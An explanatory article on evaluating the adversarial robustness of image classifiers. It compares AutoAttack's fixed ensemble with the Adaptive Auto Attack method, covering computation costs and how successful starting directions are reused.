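# Adaptive ensembles of adversarial attacks: how they save computation and when they miss weaknesses

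## What does an attack on an image classifier measure, and why combine several?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to a correctly labelled image that makes the classifier label it wrongly. The change shifts the pixel values by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and the resulting image is called an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such examples for deep neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since proposed many defences, most of them new ways of building or training the classifier. Attacks are also the main way to test a defence. An evaluator attacks every image in a test set and counts how many the classifier still labels correctly.

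That share is the model's robust accuracy, which can be much lower than its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images it classifies correctly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that one widely studied defended model classified 87% of the unaltered images correctly but only 44% after the attacks.

The second number depends on the attack as much as on the model, because a weak search misses adversarial examples and leaves the figure too high. Evaluators therefore combine attacks of different kinds into an ensemble. The standard ensemble, AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model. An adaptive ensemble adjusts during the test. It uses its early successes against a model to choose where later searches start, and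 it stops attacking images that look too hard to break. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such ensemble, Adaptive Auto Attack (A³).

### Which changes count

Robust accuracy means little without a threat model, which defines what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

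The goal is usually any wrong label at all, which makes the attack untargeted. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label.

Most work on images limits the attacker's capabilities by requiring the altered image x′ to stay within some radius ε of the original image x. Each colour value in the image runs from 0 to 1. Under the ℓ∞ distance, no single value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little. The set of permitted images is called a "ball" around the original, though the ℓ∞ ball is really a cube.

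The usual radii are those that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models set up by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), took from the literature. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour images in ten classes, they are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the ℓ∞ radius is 4/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows an attack to change one of these values by half its full range, or all of them by about 2.3/255 each.

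Researchers pick these radii so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the ball. The choice strongly affects the measured robust accuracy, which Croce and Hein found to be 48% at 4/255 and 10% at 8/255 for the same CIFAR-10 model.

Real attackers need not respect any such limit, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the ball represents them only in a very limited way. They argue for using it because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against freer ones. But a high score inside the ball doesn't show that a model can handle rotated images or stickers on road signs.

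By convention, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and weights. This is called the white-box setting, and it follows an old principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. It also makes the search for adversarial examples much easier, because the attacker can compute gradients.

### How the search works

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest logit. Here, z(j) is the logit of class j and y is the true class. An attack tries to increase a loss, a single number that grows as the model gets closer to a mistake. Three losses are commonly used.

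Cross-entropy is the loss with which most classifiers train:

CE = −z(y) + log Σ exp z(j), summing over all classes j.

It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. The margin loss compares two logits directly:

margin = (highest z(j) among the wrong classes) − z(y).

This loss is negative while the model classifies the image correctly and rises above zero exactly when the attack succeeds. Cross-entropy has no such threshold, and it can also fail numerically. If a model's logits are very large, the probability of the true class rounds to 1, the gradient rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant changes none of the model's decisions, so a model can look robust just because its logits are large.

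The margin loss is less fragile, but its size also depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a third loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that rescaling the logits doesn't change it. Across the ℓ∞ defences they tested, the margin loss did up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on a given model and never more than 5 points better.

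With a loss L in hand, the basic method is projected gradient descent (PGD), although for an attacker it climbs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. It starts from the original image plus random noise inside the ball and repeats one step:

x(t+1) = P[ x(t) + η · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ].

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same step size η. The projection P then clips the result back into the ball and into the valid range from 0 to 1. For an ℓ2 ball, the step uses the gradient scaled to length one instead of its sign. Each step requires one forward pass through the model to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

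The loss has many local peaks, and a single climb may end on a low one. Evaluators use restarts, rerunning the attack from new random points and counting the image as broken if any run succeeds. How much restarts help depends on the shape of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks, but acknowledged that isolated ones might exist.

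They also turned the attack into a defence. Adversarial training replaces each training image with an altered version that the current model finds hard, and then adjusts the weights θ to classify that version correctly. As a formula, the training looks for

min over θ of the average, over images x with label y, of [ max over permitted changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Adversarial training, which uses PGD to find the inner maximum, has held up better than any other defence. The 87% and 44% above are for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, which had a reported robust accuracy of 47%. AutoAttack lowered that figure by only three points, so the conjecture does fairly well on this model, but it does much worse on models of other designs.

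### What success and failure prove

An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the model can be fooled on that image, since anyone can feed the altered image to the model and see the wrong label. If the attack finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have been poor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this asymmetry as one between an attacker, who has to show only one successful attack, and a defender, who has to show that no attack can succeed.

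It follows that measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. Every image that the attack broke is truly breakable, and some of the survivors may be as well, so the true figure can only be equal or lower. Computing the true figure exactly is out of reach for networks of useful size. As Croce and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard for ℓp balls even with a single-layer network, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Some methods approach from the other side and prove, for particular images, that the ball contains no adversarial example. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound:

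certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

Occasionally the certified lower bound and the upper bound measured by attacks are close. One model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had a certified accuracy of 93.32%, and AutoAttack lowered its measured robust accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy on that test set lies between the two. For most models the certificates are far too weak to be useful, which leaves only the upper bound.

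Liu and colleagues use different wording, describing evaluation as looking for a model's "lower bound of robustness". They mean the lowest accuracy that any permitted attack could force, which is the true robust accuracy. Their attack approaches that value from above, so the accuracy it returns is still an upper bound, like that of any other attack.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, count errors instead of correct answers, so any attack gives a lower bound on the true adversarial risk rather than an upper bound on accuracy. They call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. PixelDefend, a 2017 defence for CIFAR-10, had an accuracy of 75% under the original attack and below 10% under their stronger one, so its obscurity to the original attack was at least 65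 percentage points.

Two attacks on the same model under the same threat model are therefore easy to rank. The lower figure is closer to the truth, provided that the altered images lie inside the ball.

### Gradient masking

A model has gradient masking when adversarial examples exist in the ball but following the gradient does not lead an attacker to them, for instance because the model contains a step with no meaningful derivative. Designers may cause this on purpose or by accident. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference whose claims of white-box robustness had no proof, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

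PGD can fail because a model is robust or because it masks its gradients, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Running PGD with more steps or restarts may not distinguish the two cases. An attack that uses other information often will, which is the main reason to test with several attacks.

The attacks in an ensemble have to differ in kind. Carlini and colleagues warn against combining near-copies such as PGD and the older Basic Iterative Method, which are almost identical apart from the random start. They recommend including at least one attack that uses no gradients. They also advise scoring each image separately and counting it as broken if any attack breaks it. Average success rates alone don't show when two attacks break different images.

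### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack along these lines and fixed every setting in advance, so that nobody has to tune it for a new defence. Its four members run in this order:

1. APGD-CE is an untargeted attack on the cross-entropy loss. APGD, or Auto-PGD, is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself. It begins with steps of 2ε, and at set checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After a halving it resumes from the best point so far. It makes one run of 100 steps.
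2. Targeted APGD uses a targeted form of the DLR loss. It takes the nine wrong classes with the highest logits and makes a separate run of 100 steps towards each. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class.
3. Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary between the true class and a target class, again for nine targets. The image is broken if that change fits inside the ball.
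4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters randomly placed squares of the image, looks at the resulting scores and keeps the alterations that help, for up to 5,000 queries to the model.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones. The other three attacks therefore skip any image that APGD-CE breaks, but all four run on an image that none of them can break. Apart from random variation, the order of the attacks affects only the amount of computation, which is split very unevenly among the four, and not the final count of broken images.

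Croce and Hein published each attack's results separately, which shows what combining the attacks adds. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five of the CIFAR-10 models they tested, all at an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Defence | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled data | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
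| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Replacement for the softmax cross-entropy loss | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-winners-take-all activation | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

An evaluator who ran only APGD-CE would have measured the third model's accuracy under attack at 89%, although the attacks could break every image. FAB broke no images on the last model, so its 79.28% there is the model's clean accuracy. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did best on that model. Targeted APGD was the most consistent of the four attacks, staying within 12 percentage points of the best one on every model in the main comparison.

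The second row shows a different benefit. The ensemble's 26.93% is lower than any single attack's figure because the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

The first row shows a model with ordinary adversarial training and no masking. On this model, the other three attacks together improved on targeted APGD by only 0.01 percentage points, which is one image in a test set of 10,000. Using different attacks helps when one of them fails, but on many models it adds almost nothing.

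Combining several attacks proved useful across the field. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models from published defences, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten points. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack, and it is still used that way. RobustBench adopted it for its leaderboard, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) also treats AutoAttack as the current standard tool.

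### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In most of this literature, an adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence, so a plainer name is a defence-specific attack. Carlini and colleagues take the word from computer security, where an adaptive adversary adapts to what the defender has done. The designer reads the defence's paper and code, guesses why standard attacks would fail, and writes a loss or a search that avoids the obstacle. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did this for thirteen published defences and got past all of them, although nearly all had already undergone some adaptive evaluation by their own inventors. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that such attacks "cannot be automated".

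By contrast, an adaptive ensemble can be used on a new defence without being redesigned. A³ runs the same procedure with the same parameters on every model, and adjusts its behaviour during a test using statistics from its own earlier attempts. It requires no theory of why the defence might work, but if every search in its repertoire fails on a model, it has few successes to adapt to.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) had already used the name Adaptive AutoAttack, and the same abbreviation, A³, for a different tool in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Their tool builds defence-specific attacks by searching through combinations of known attacks, loss functions and modifications to the network for one that suits the defence being tested. On 10 of 24 defences it produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and its results on the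 rest were similar or slightly better. This qualifies the verdict of Tramèr and colleagues but doesn't overturn it, because Yao and colleagues claim to automate only part of the work and leave the invention of new building blocks to people.

AutoAttack is slightly adaptive, because APGD adjusts its step size to its progress on each image. But it doesn't use results from one image to guide its attacks on another, and it runs every attack on each image that survives the earlier ones, even when success looks unlikely.

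## Where does the cost of a fixed ensemble go?

Nearly all of AutoAttack's computation goes to the images that survive all four of its attacks. Liu and colleagues counted AutoAttack's forward and backward passes on 47 defended models, and their counts show how much computation each surviving image takes.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in that comparison is a large network trained adversarially with extra unlabelled data. Of 10,000 test images, 6,588 survived AutoAttack, which made 51.20 million forward passes and 12.90 million backward passes. That is about 7,800 forward and 1,960 backward passes per surviving image.

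Two weaker models give similar results. One was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robust accuracy. The other was adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of tiny images, but in a hundred classes), with training stopped early to avoid overfitting.

| Model | Surviving images | Forward passes (millions) | Backward passes (millions) | Forward per survivor | Backward per survivor |
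|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled data, CIFAR-10 | 6,588 | 51.20 | 12.90 | 7,772 | 1,958 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 5,308 | 42.00 | 10.40 | 7,913 | 1,959 |
| Early stopping, CIFAR-100 | 1,895 | 15.28 | 4.00 | 8,063 | 2,111 |

The first model has 3.5 times as many surviving images as the third, but AutoAttack uses nearly the same amount of computation per surviving image on both. On the third model, it broke almost two images for every one that survived. If broken images took much computation, the third model's last two figures would be far higher than those of the other models.

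### Counting the steps

The settings that Croce and Hein chose for AutoAttack account for these numbers. An image that survives everything goes through the following:

| Attack | Work on one surviving image | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 1 run of 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| Targeted APGD | 9 runs of 100 steps | 900 | 900 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 runs of 100 steps | 1,800 | 900 |
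| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 7,800 | 1,900 |

FAB needs two forward passes per step instead of one because it also checks whether the new point has crossed the boundary. Square Attack makes no backward passes but still accounts for about half of the 9,700 passes. FAB accounts for 28%, and the two APGD attacks together account for 21%.

AutoAttack can use very little computation on an image it breaks. Liu and colleagues also ran it on an undefended ImageNet model, which classified 3,837 of 5,000 images correctly before the attack and none afterwards. The test took 0.40 million forward and 0.39 million backward passes, or just over 100 of each per attacked image, which is one complete run of APGD-CE. Attacks on an undefended model usually succeed within a few steps, so APGD-CE evidently finishes its 100 steps even after it has succeeded. Even so, an image that survives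 every attack takes nearly 50 times as much computation as one that the first attack breaks.

Putting the two costs together gives a simple estimate for a whole test:

total passes ≈ 9,700 × (surviving images) + 200 × (broken images).

The second term is slightly too low because some images break only under a later attack, but the estimate is still within 2% of the reported total for all three models in the first table. By this estimate, survivors took more than 99% of the passes on the first model, about 98% on the TRADES model and about 95% on the CIFAR-100 model.

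Better defences therefore take more computation to test. On the same 5,000 ImageNet images, a defended model with a robust accuracy of 38% needed 24 times as many passes as the undefended model.

Running times show the same pattern. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports AutoAttack's running times on networks of one design, ResNet-18, adversarially trained on different datasets. The test took 5,970 seconds on CIFAR-10, where 46.12% of the images survived, and 2,967 seconds on CIFAR-100, where 22.53% did. Both are about 1.3 seconds per surviving image, but the figure was closer to 2 seconds on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

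### What the later attacks add

The computation spent on later attacks isn't necessarily wasted, because they might be breaking images that the earlier ones missed. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) tested this by switching AutoAttack's components on and off, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models from RobustBench. Three rely on adversarial training: a wide convolutional network (M1), a smaller convolutional network (M2) and a vision transformer (M3). The fourth masks its gradients, and Square Attack made a large difference on it.

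The table gives their results for the first three models, without random starting noise. The success rate is the share of the 1,000 images that the model gets wrong after the attacks. Passes are forward and backward passes combined, averaged over all 1,000 images.

| Model and threat model | Success, APGD-CE only | Success, both APGD attacks | Success, all four | Passes, both APGD attacks | Passes, all four |
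|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, ℓ∞ | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 1,440 | 6,683 |
| M2, ℓ∞ | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 1,260 | 5,792 |
| M3, ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 1,262 | 5,755 |
| M1, ℓ2 | 16.1% | 17.2% | 17.2% | 1,709 | 8,112 |
| M2, ℓ2 | 32.4% | 34.2% | 34.2% | 1,388 | 6,476 |
| M3, ℓ2 | 27.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 1,500 | 7,029 |

Targeted APGD adds between one and four percentage points to what APGD-CE achieves alone. FAB and Square Attack break one additional image in the third row and none in the other rows. On M1 under ℓ∞, those two attacks took 1,893 of the 2,449 seconds and broke no images.

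These counts also support the step-by-step accounting above. With 678 survivors on M1, Square Attack should add 678 × 5,000 passes, or 3,390 per image across all 1,000 images. Melis and colleagues measured 3,393. FAB added 1,850 per image, or about 2,730 per survivor, which is close to three passes for each of its 900 steps.

They repeated every test with random starting noise and with Expectation over Transformation (EoT), which averages the loss over randomly transformed copies of the image and is meant for defences that contain randomness. Neither changed the final success rate by more than about 0.2 percentage points, and sometimes the rate fell. The EoT result is weak evidence, because switching EoT on added only about seven passes per image to the two APGD attacks, and averaging over many copies would have added far more. The result for starting noise is more informative, but it only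 compares starting from the original image with starting from a random point near it, so choosing the starting point well might still help.

A sample of 1,000 images is also too small to show very small gains. On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, Croce and Hein found that targeted APGD alone reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model to 44.28%, and the whole ensemble reduced it to 44.04%. The other three attacks therefore succeeded on 24 more images. A sample of 1,000 would contain two or three of these on average.

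Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full ensemble for cases where gradient masking is suspected. That would cut the number of passes by a factor of four to five. However, evaluators often don't know whether a new defence masks gradients.

### What a faster test is worth

For a single model, the running time is tolerable. On one consumer graphics card, Gao and colleagues needed about 100 minutes to run AutoAttack on the ResNet-18 model for CIFAR-10 and just over 11 hours for a larger network, WideResNet-34. PGD with 20 steps took one minute on ResNet-18 but overestimated robust accuracy by five points. On WideResNet-34, it took seven minutes and overestimated robust accuracy by four points.

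Running time matters more when researchers have to test repeatedly. Robust accuracy can decline late in adversarial training, so a developer would like to measure it after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and keep the best version. Gao and colleagues trained for 100 epochs. Testing the larger network after each one, at 11 hours per test, would take more than six weeks, though the early, weaker versions would take less time.

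Researchers sometimes save computation by using a weaker attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained and tested a large collection of models to measure how robustness grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of the training data. For those measurements they replaced AutoAttack with a 40-step PGD attack, which needs much less computation but gives accuracies about one percentage point higher. An error of that size hardly affects a broad trend, but it would matter in a ranking, since one of the recent CIFAR-10 records they cite improved on its predecessor by only 0.38 points, from 70.69% to 71.07%.

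Wang (2026) had a single graphics card and so ran a reduced version of the test in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. On the CIFAR datasets, Wang used a quarter of the test images, ran 40 steps instead of 100, and left out FAB. The resulting accuracies were about half a point above those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Wang argues that the comparisons remain fair because the same reductions applied to every model. That seems reasonable for similar models, but less so if one model's weaknesses take longer to find than another's.

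A test can use less computation without being weaker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an attack called BETA ran about five times faster than AutoAttack on leading RobustBench models and estimated their robustness at least as well.

### Two places to save

Removing attacks from the ensemble reduces total computation but does not correct the imbalance. If an evaluator runs only the two APGD attacks on M1, the 678 survivors still take about 94% of the passes. An adaptive ensemble instead changes how the search is spread over the images, which it can do in two ways.

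An adaptive ensemble can start its searches from better points. Some images survive an early attack but break in a later run, and every failed run on such an image adds computation. If successful searches against a particular model tend to start in similar ways, later searches could start the same way and succeed sooner.

An adaptive ensemble can also do less work on images it is unlikely to break. Liu and colleagues argue that giving every image the same number of steps wastes many of them on the hardest images, and that with a limited budget, using those steps on other images would break more of them. The potential saving is large because images that survive every attack account for almost all the computation. But nobody knows in advance which images can't be broken, and an image that the evaluator gives up on still counts as correctly classified, so giving up too early makes the model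 look more robust than it is.

Better starting points make it safer to give up on an image after a few failures, because they reduce the number of attempts that a breakable image needs. On their own, they save nothing on an image that has no adversarial example, since no starting point can break it.

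## How does an adaptive ensemble choose its starting directions?

Before each run of its main attack, A³ takes a few steps that push some of the model's logits up and others down. The attack then starts from the resulting point. In the first restart, A³ randomly picks which logits to push. From the second restart on, it favours choices similar to those that worked in the first.

Ordinary PGD picks its starting points at random, without using the logits. These points differ in thousands of colour values, but Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the model's logits differ little between them. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, made ten random starts for each of 100 images, and found that the logits at two starts were on average only 0.38 apart. The gradients at different starts had an average cosine similarity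 of 0.90, where 1 means that they point the same way, so PGD often ends in the same place from different starts.

Adversarial training pushes a model to give nearly the same output everywhere in the ball, so random noise adds the least variety on these models, which are also the hardest to test.

### Random directions in the output

Tashiro and colleagues proposed to spread the starts out in the space of logits instead. Their method, output diversified initialization (ODI), works like this for each restart:

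1. Pick a random point x(0) in the ball, as PGD does.
2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. The list of weights, w, is the direction of diversification.
3. Take N steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits, w·z = Σ w(j) z(j):

 x(k+1) = P[ x(k) + η · sign(∇(w·z(x(k)))) ].

4. Start the attack from x(N).

The update is a PGD step with the weighted sum of logits in place of the loss. A positive weight pushes that class's logit up, and a negative weight pushes it down. If w were −1 for the true class y, +1 for one wrong class j and 0 for the rest, the weighted sum would be z(j) − z(y), and the start would already be a small targeted attack toward class j. Few random draws are close to these weights. Half of all draws give the true class a positive weight, which on its own makes the correct answer more secure.

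Tashiro and colleagues used two steps of size ε, enough to move a colour value across its entire permitted range. They also tried up to 16 steps and smaller step sizes, with the total always at least 2ε. The mean robust accuracy of their test model stayed between 44.42% and 44.47%.

With ODI, the average distance between the logits of two starts rose 17-fold, from 0.38 to 6.41, although the starts were only about 1.5 times as far apart in pixel values. The cosine similarity of the gradients fell to 0.67. Two steps of ordinary PGD from random noise gave a logit distance of only 0.43, so the variety comes from the random weights, not the extra steps.

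The more varied starts also broke more images. Tashiro and colleagues attacked six published CIFAR-10 defences with PGD, using 20 restarts of 20 steps with either noise or ODI. Robust accuracy was lower with ODI on all six. The smallest difference was 0.84 percentage points, on a model trained with extra unlabelled data. The largest was on feature scattering, a defence that perturbs its training images according to their features instead of their labels. That model's accuracy was 59.69% with one noisy start, 56.49% with 20 noisy starts, and 39.52% with 20 ODI starts.

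A single ODI start can still be worse than random noise. Tashiro and colleagues observed this in some of their first restarts and explained that a random direction may lead the attack to a poor local peak. ODI compensates by trying many directions, each of which takes a complete run of the attack.

### Which directions lead to success

Liu and colleagues ran ODI on 11 defended models with 50 restarts to find out whether some directions work better than others on a given model. Each restart had seven initialization steps and 30 attack steps, with a step size that shrank from ε towards zero. They recorded the direction of diversification for each successful run.

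ODI's weights are more useful to record than pixel noise. "Push the true class down" means the same thing for every image, so experience with one image might carry over to another, whereas the effect of brightening a particular pixel depends on the image. ODI draws each weight uniformly from −1 to 1, so its average over all runs should be close to zero. If its average over the successful runs is well away from zero, the weight is related to success.

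Liu and colleagues report three patterns. On most models, the successful starting directions lowered the true class's score and raised the score of the class the image ended up in. This seems a sensible way to begin, since an attack has to achieve the same thing. On others, including models trained with feature scattering or adversarial interpolation (which trains on perturbed images with matching adjusted labels), the successful directions raised both scores. On a model trained with manifold regularisation, which penalises abrupt changes in the network's output, they raised the true class's score and lowered the wrong class's, so successful runs typically began by moving the image further from misclassification.

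Liu and colleagues suggest that if the true class's score first goes up on a model, that model is masking its gradients. This is plausible because when the gradient near the original image is misleading, an attack may do better starting from a point further away, even if the loss there is lower.

*Supplementary Material for “Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack”* reports the averages for 12 models. It groups the successful runs by the wrong class the image ended up in, and ranks the wrong classes by their logits on the unaltered image. The runner-up is the wrong class with the highest logit. The table gives the average weights for six of the models.

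| Defence | Ended in runner-up: true class | Ended in runner-up: runner-up | Ended in next class: true class | Ended in next class: that class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Robust pruning (HYDRA) | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0.45 |
| Pre-training on other data | −0.07 | 0.29 | −0.13 | 0.42 |
| Feature scattering | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
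| Adversarial interpolation | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Manifold regularisation | 0.23 | −0.09 | 0.15 | −0.12 |

The large positive weights on the final class mainly show that the starting direction affects which class an image ends up in. They are weaker evidence than they seem that the direction affects whether the attack works. If every start succeeded on some model, directions that favour class j would still tend to send the image to class j, so the average weight on the final class would be positive even though the direction made no difference to success.

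The weight on the true class doesn't have this problem, since no successful run ends there. If every start succeeded, this weight would average zero. On the eight models that Liu and colleagues put in the ordinary group, the average is close to zero (−0.07 to 0.09) for images that ended in the runner-up class and slightly lower (−0.19 to 0.00) for those that ended in the next class.

Chance could account for much of that. On the pre-training model, images that ended in the runner-up class have an average weight of −0.23 on the *lowest*-ranked class, even though that class should hardly matter. Some rows must also rest on very few images, because one average for adversarial weight perturbation is 0.98, which is almost impossible to reach with more than one or two draws between −1 and 1.

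The evidence is much better for the unusual models. On adversarial interpolation, the average weight on the true class is between 0.22 and 0.31 for all nine wrong classes. On manifold regularisation, it is positive for all nine, while the average weight on the final class is negative for all nine, even though sorting by final class should make it positive. The supplement also groups a third defence, max-margin adversarial training, with the models on which both classes go up, but its average weight on the true class is negative for four of the nine wrong classes.

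The claim that each model has its own bias is well supported for a few models that probably mask their gradients. For ordinary adversarially trained models, the data show at most a slight bias toward lowering the true class's score.

### Turning successes into new directions

A³ uses these biases through a rule called adaptive direction initialization (ADI). Its first restart is plain ODI with seven initialization steps. ADI collects the directions of all successful runs into a set W and, for each position c in the list of weights, keeps only the sign of the sum:

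κ(c) = sign( Σ w(c) ), summing over all directions w in W.

For an image that survived, it then builds a new direction in three parts:

- The weight for the true class is a random number between −0.5 and 0.1 if κ for the true class is negative, or between −0.1 and 0.5 if it is positive.
- ADI picks one wrong class at random and gives it a weight of −0.8 or 0.8, according to its sign in κ. Liu and colleagues found that the exact size made little difference.
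- Every other class gets a random weight between −1 and 1, as in ODI.

Suppose that a model has three classes and that three runs succeeded in the first restart. The weights are in the order true class, runner-up, third class:

| | True class | Runner-up | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Second success | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Third success | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
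| Sum | −0.5 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Sign | − | + | − |

The true class has a negative sign, so its new weight comes from the range −0.5 to 0.1. Say it is −0.3. If ADI then picks the runner-up as its random wrong class, that class gets 0.8 and the third class gets any value from −1 to 1, perhaps 0.45. The next start for this image would then follow the gradient of

−0.3 z(true) + 0.8 z(runner-up) + 0.45 z(third).

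If ADI picks the third class instead, that class gets −0.8 and the runner-up gets the free value.

The rule discards a lot of information. The runner-up had a positive weight in all three successes. The third class had a positive weight in two of them, but a single −0.5 made its sum negative. ADI counts that sum of −0.2 as much as the sum of 1.6. With thousands of successes, a single run matters less, but a sum near zero still counts as much as a large one.

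Most of each new direction also stays random. Eight of the ten weights on CIFAR-10, and 998 of the 1,000 on ImageNet, come from the same distribution as in ODI.

A³ takes seven initialization steps before the 25 attack steps of its first restart, so initialization makes up 22% of that restart's steps. Tashiro and colleagues used two initialization steps and found no benefit from taking more. They tested this on just one ordinary adversarially trained model, so longer initialization may help on models that mask their gradients.

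The published description is unclear about how often ADI draws a new direction. Liu and colleagues' written algorithm computes the adaptive directions during the first restart and reuses them later. Taken literally, this means a surviving image would keep one direction for the rest of the test, and only the pixel noise would change between restarts. But they also say the random weights are meant to make the starts more diverse, which fits better with a fresh draw at each restart.

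### Classes or ranks

The meaning of each position in the list of weights is also unclear. The worked example assumed that the first position always belongs to the true class, the second to the runner-up, and so on, which is how the supplement arranges its averages. But the printed formula numbers the classes from 1 to C, which would normally mean that each position belongs to a fixed class such as "cat".

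The two readings can give opposite directions. Take the same three successes, and suppose that they came from a cat image with dog as its runner-up, a dog image with deer as its runner-up, and a deer image with cat as its runner-up. Adding up the weights by class gives different sums:

| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat image | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Dog image | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Deer image | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
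| Sum | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

On this reading, the next dog image would probably start with its true class pushed up, whereas every image probably starts with its true class pushed down when the sums follow the ranks. Adding by class mixes cases in which "dog" is the right answer with cases in which it is wrong, and CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image. A bias that concerns the true class would therefore mostly disappear from the sum.

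### What happens when the directions are reversed

Liu and colleagues tested the rule by comparing ADI with ODI and with a version of ADI that reverses every adaptive direction. Each method used five restarts of 30 attack steps, with ten initialization steps per restart. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for six of the 11 models.

| Defence | Reversed ADI | ODI | ADI |
|---|---|---|---|
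| Extra unlabelled data | 59.81 | 59.80 | 59.63 |
| Pre-training on other data | 55.48 | 55.11 | 54.96 |
| Feature scattering | 40.90 | 38.68 | 38.29 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 41.14 | 37.95 | 37.19 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 55.47 | 42.52 | 40.01 |
| Manifold regularisation | 24.82 | 9.99 | 7.75 |

ADI was the strongest of the three methods on all 11 models, and reversed ADI was the weakest. On seven models, including the first two in the table, ADI improved on ODI by only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points, or 10 to 18 images out of 10,000. Its gains were larger on the other four, reaching 2.51 points on the adversarial interpolation model.

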